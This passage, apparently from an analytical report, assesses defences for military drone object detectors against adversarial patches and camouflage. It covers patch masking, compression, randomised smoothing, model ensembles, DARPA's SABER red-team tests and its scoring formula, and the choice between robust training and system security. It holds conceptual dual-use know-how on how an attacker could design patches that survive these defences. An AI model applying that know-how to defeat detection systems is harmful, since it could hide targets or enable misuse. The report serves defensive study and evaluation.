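In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that smooth patches can look normal beside cluttered areas such as construction sites. Woo and Lee similarly cite a benchmark suggesting that a defence's accuracy in locating patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. Masking is even less suitable against a pattern that covers a whole truck, because it would mask the truck too.

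HEART's tutorial uses JPEG compression as its defence, which discards fine detail. This helps against random noise, but designers of printed patches already make them smooth so that they still work when photographed. Compression therefore raised confidence only from 0.36 to 0.42.

These defences might do even worse against an attacker who planned for them. Wang and colleagues designed the second patch on the detector alone, without the masking or compression step. An attacker who included either step could look for a patch that PAD fails to detect or that survives compression. ARMOR's test was harder because the patch was designed against the complete defence.

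Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of each frame and combines the results. Against the first patch, it did no better than ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues consider it impractical because it needs thousands of passes per frame. If a drone's computer runs 30 passes a second, 1,000 passes take 33 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 670 metres in that time.

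A patch finder could still be useful as an alarm. Woo and Lee recommend looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and checking for consistency between video frames, as the defences against FlyTrap did. A drone that found a strange square on a roof could send the image to its operator or look again from another angle, without reconstructing what was underneath.

### Running several models

A drone could also run two detectors and accept a detection from either. Wang and colleagues did not test this. However, their patch lowered YOLOv3's confidence to 0.36 after ordinary training, but YOLOv11n's only to 0.55, so a second, smaller detector might have found some cars that the first missed.

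If each detector misses 40% of patched vehicles and the misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 16% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a patch that fools one detector often fools another. The drone would also have to run both networks on every frame and would act on both sets of false detections.

An attacker who knows or guesses which two models are combined can design one patch against both. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed on several networks together also fooled a network the attacker had never seen. Combining models therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. RAND's replacement models work differently, since only one is in use at a time.

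### SABER's field tests

HEART tests a model on stored images, without the camera, tracker or operator. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to test complete systems in the field through its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

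SABER hires a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles that other teams have built. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that attention had been "overly focused on the model" when attackers could also target the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points of attack, including probing a model to extract information about it and placing an adversarial patch in its view.

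The two-year programme begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of tests on a ground vehicle and nine on a drone with rotors. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle and make the drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. It must also contend with several sensors, such as ordinary and thermal cameras, and a human supervisor. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the tests will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. This comparison would help show how much an attacker gains from knowing the model, which RAND could measure only on small digital images.

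Bastian scores the red team with

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the attack's time and cost on a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 40% under attack, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* and *C* are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. An attack that lowers the success rate to 20% raises *R* to 2.4, which is the 20% improvement that DARPA wants by the third of four experiments. But halving the attack's cost would raise *R* just as much without making any more missions fail, so the results will be hard to interpret unless DARPA reports the three parts separately.

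The definition also needs care in the drone tests, because Bastian's chart lists the drone's failure rate as the measure of performance under attack. If the team put that rate into the formula, a more damaging attack would lower the score.

DARPA has since hired several companies. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated the same month. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May and leads the work on physical attacks. If the two years started with the February awards, the drone tests would begin around March 2027.

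Outsiders may learn little from HEART's tests because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The red team will look for vulnerabilities and report them to the teams whose systems it attacks, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme's scope.

### Robust models or safer systems

After finding a weakness, the developer still has to decide whether to retrain the model or protect the system around it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should protect the system. Robust training reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as standard training.

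Their basic calculation leaves out the training cost. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by *z*. If every error costs the same, robustness pays only when

*z* < *A* × *p*.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. This is a demanding standard, even though Raff and colleagues favour the robust model by assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one.

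Their argument is about companies that seldom face attacks, and they accept that some uses do need robust models. An attack drone is a good candidate, because its targets have every reason to hide from it. Suppose a robust detector finds 4 percentage points fewer of the plain trucks but 30 points more of the camouflaged ones. The two effects balance when

4 × (1 − *p*) = 30 × *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 12%.

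The robust detector then finds more trucks overall if more than about one in eight has effective camouflage. Stripes that don't fool the detector shouldn't count toward that share. ARMOR also weakens the argument that robust detectors take too many resources to train, because it needs no extra labels or computed attacks.

The National Academies advise the US Air Force to use both approaches but to put system security first, starting with limiting the enemy's access to the model and its data. For a drone, this includes encrypting the stored network. They also recommend red-team tests, adversarial training against the weaknesses those tests reveal, and software that monitors the model's performance in use. But they caution that models cannot reliably detect when an input differs from their training data, so the monitoring software may miss a detector's error on a strangely painted truck.

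Other sensors can catch some of what a camera misses, as RAND argued, but they add weight and cost. A human check is cheaper if the drone already has a video link. An operator who reviews only proposed strikes can reject a decoy or a civilian vehicle that the software has labelled as a target, but won't see a truck that the software missed.

For the drone's owner, a missed truck usually means a wasted flight, but a false detection can kill civilians. Human review works best against false detections, the more serious error, while robust training is more useful against camouflage that hides a vehicle. If the drone has no link to an operator, like the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, its developer has to rely on the model, the other sensors and rules set before launch, such as limits on where the drone may strike.
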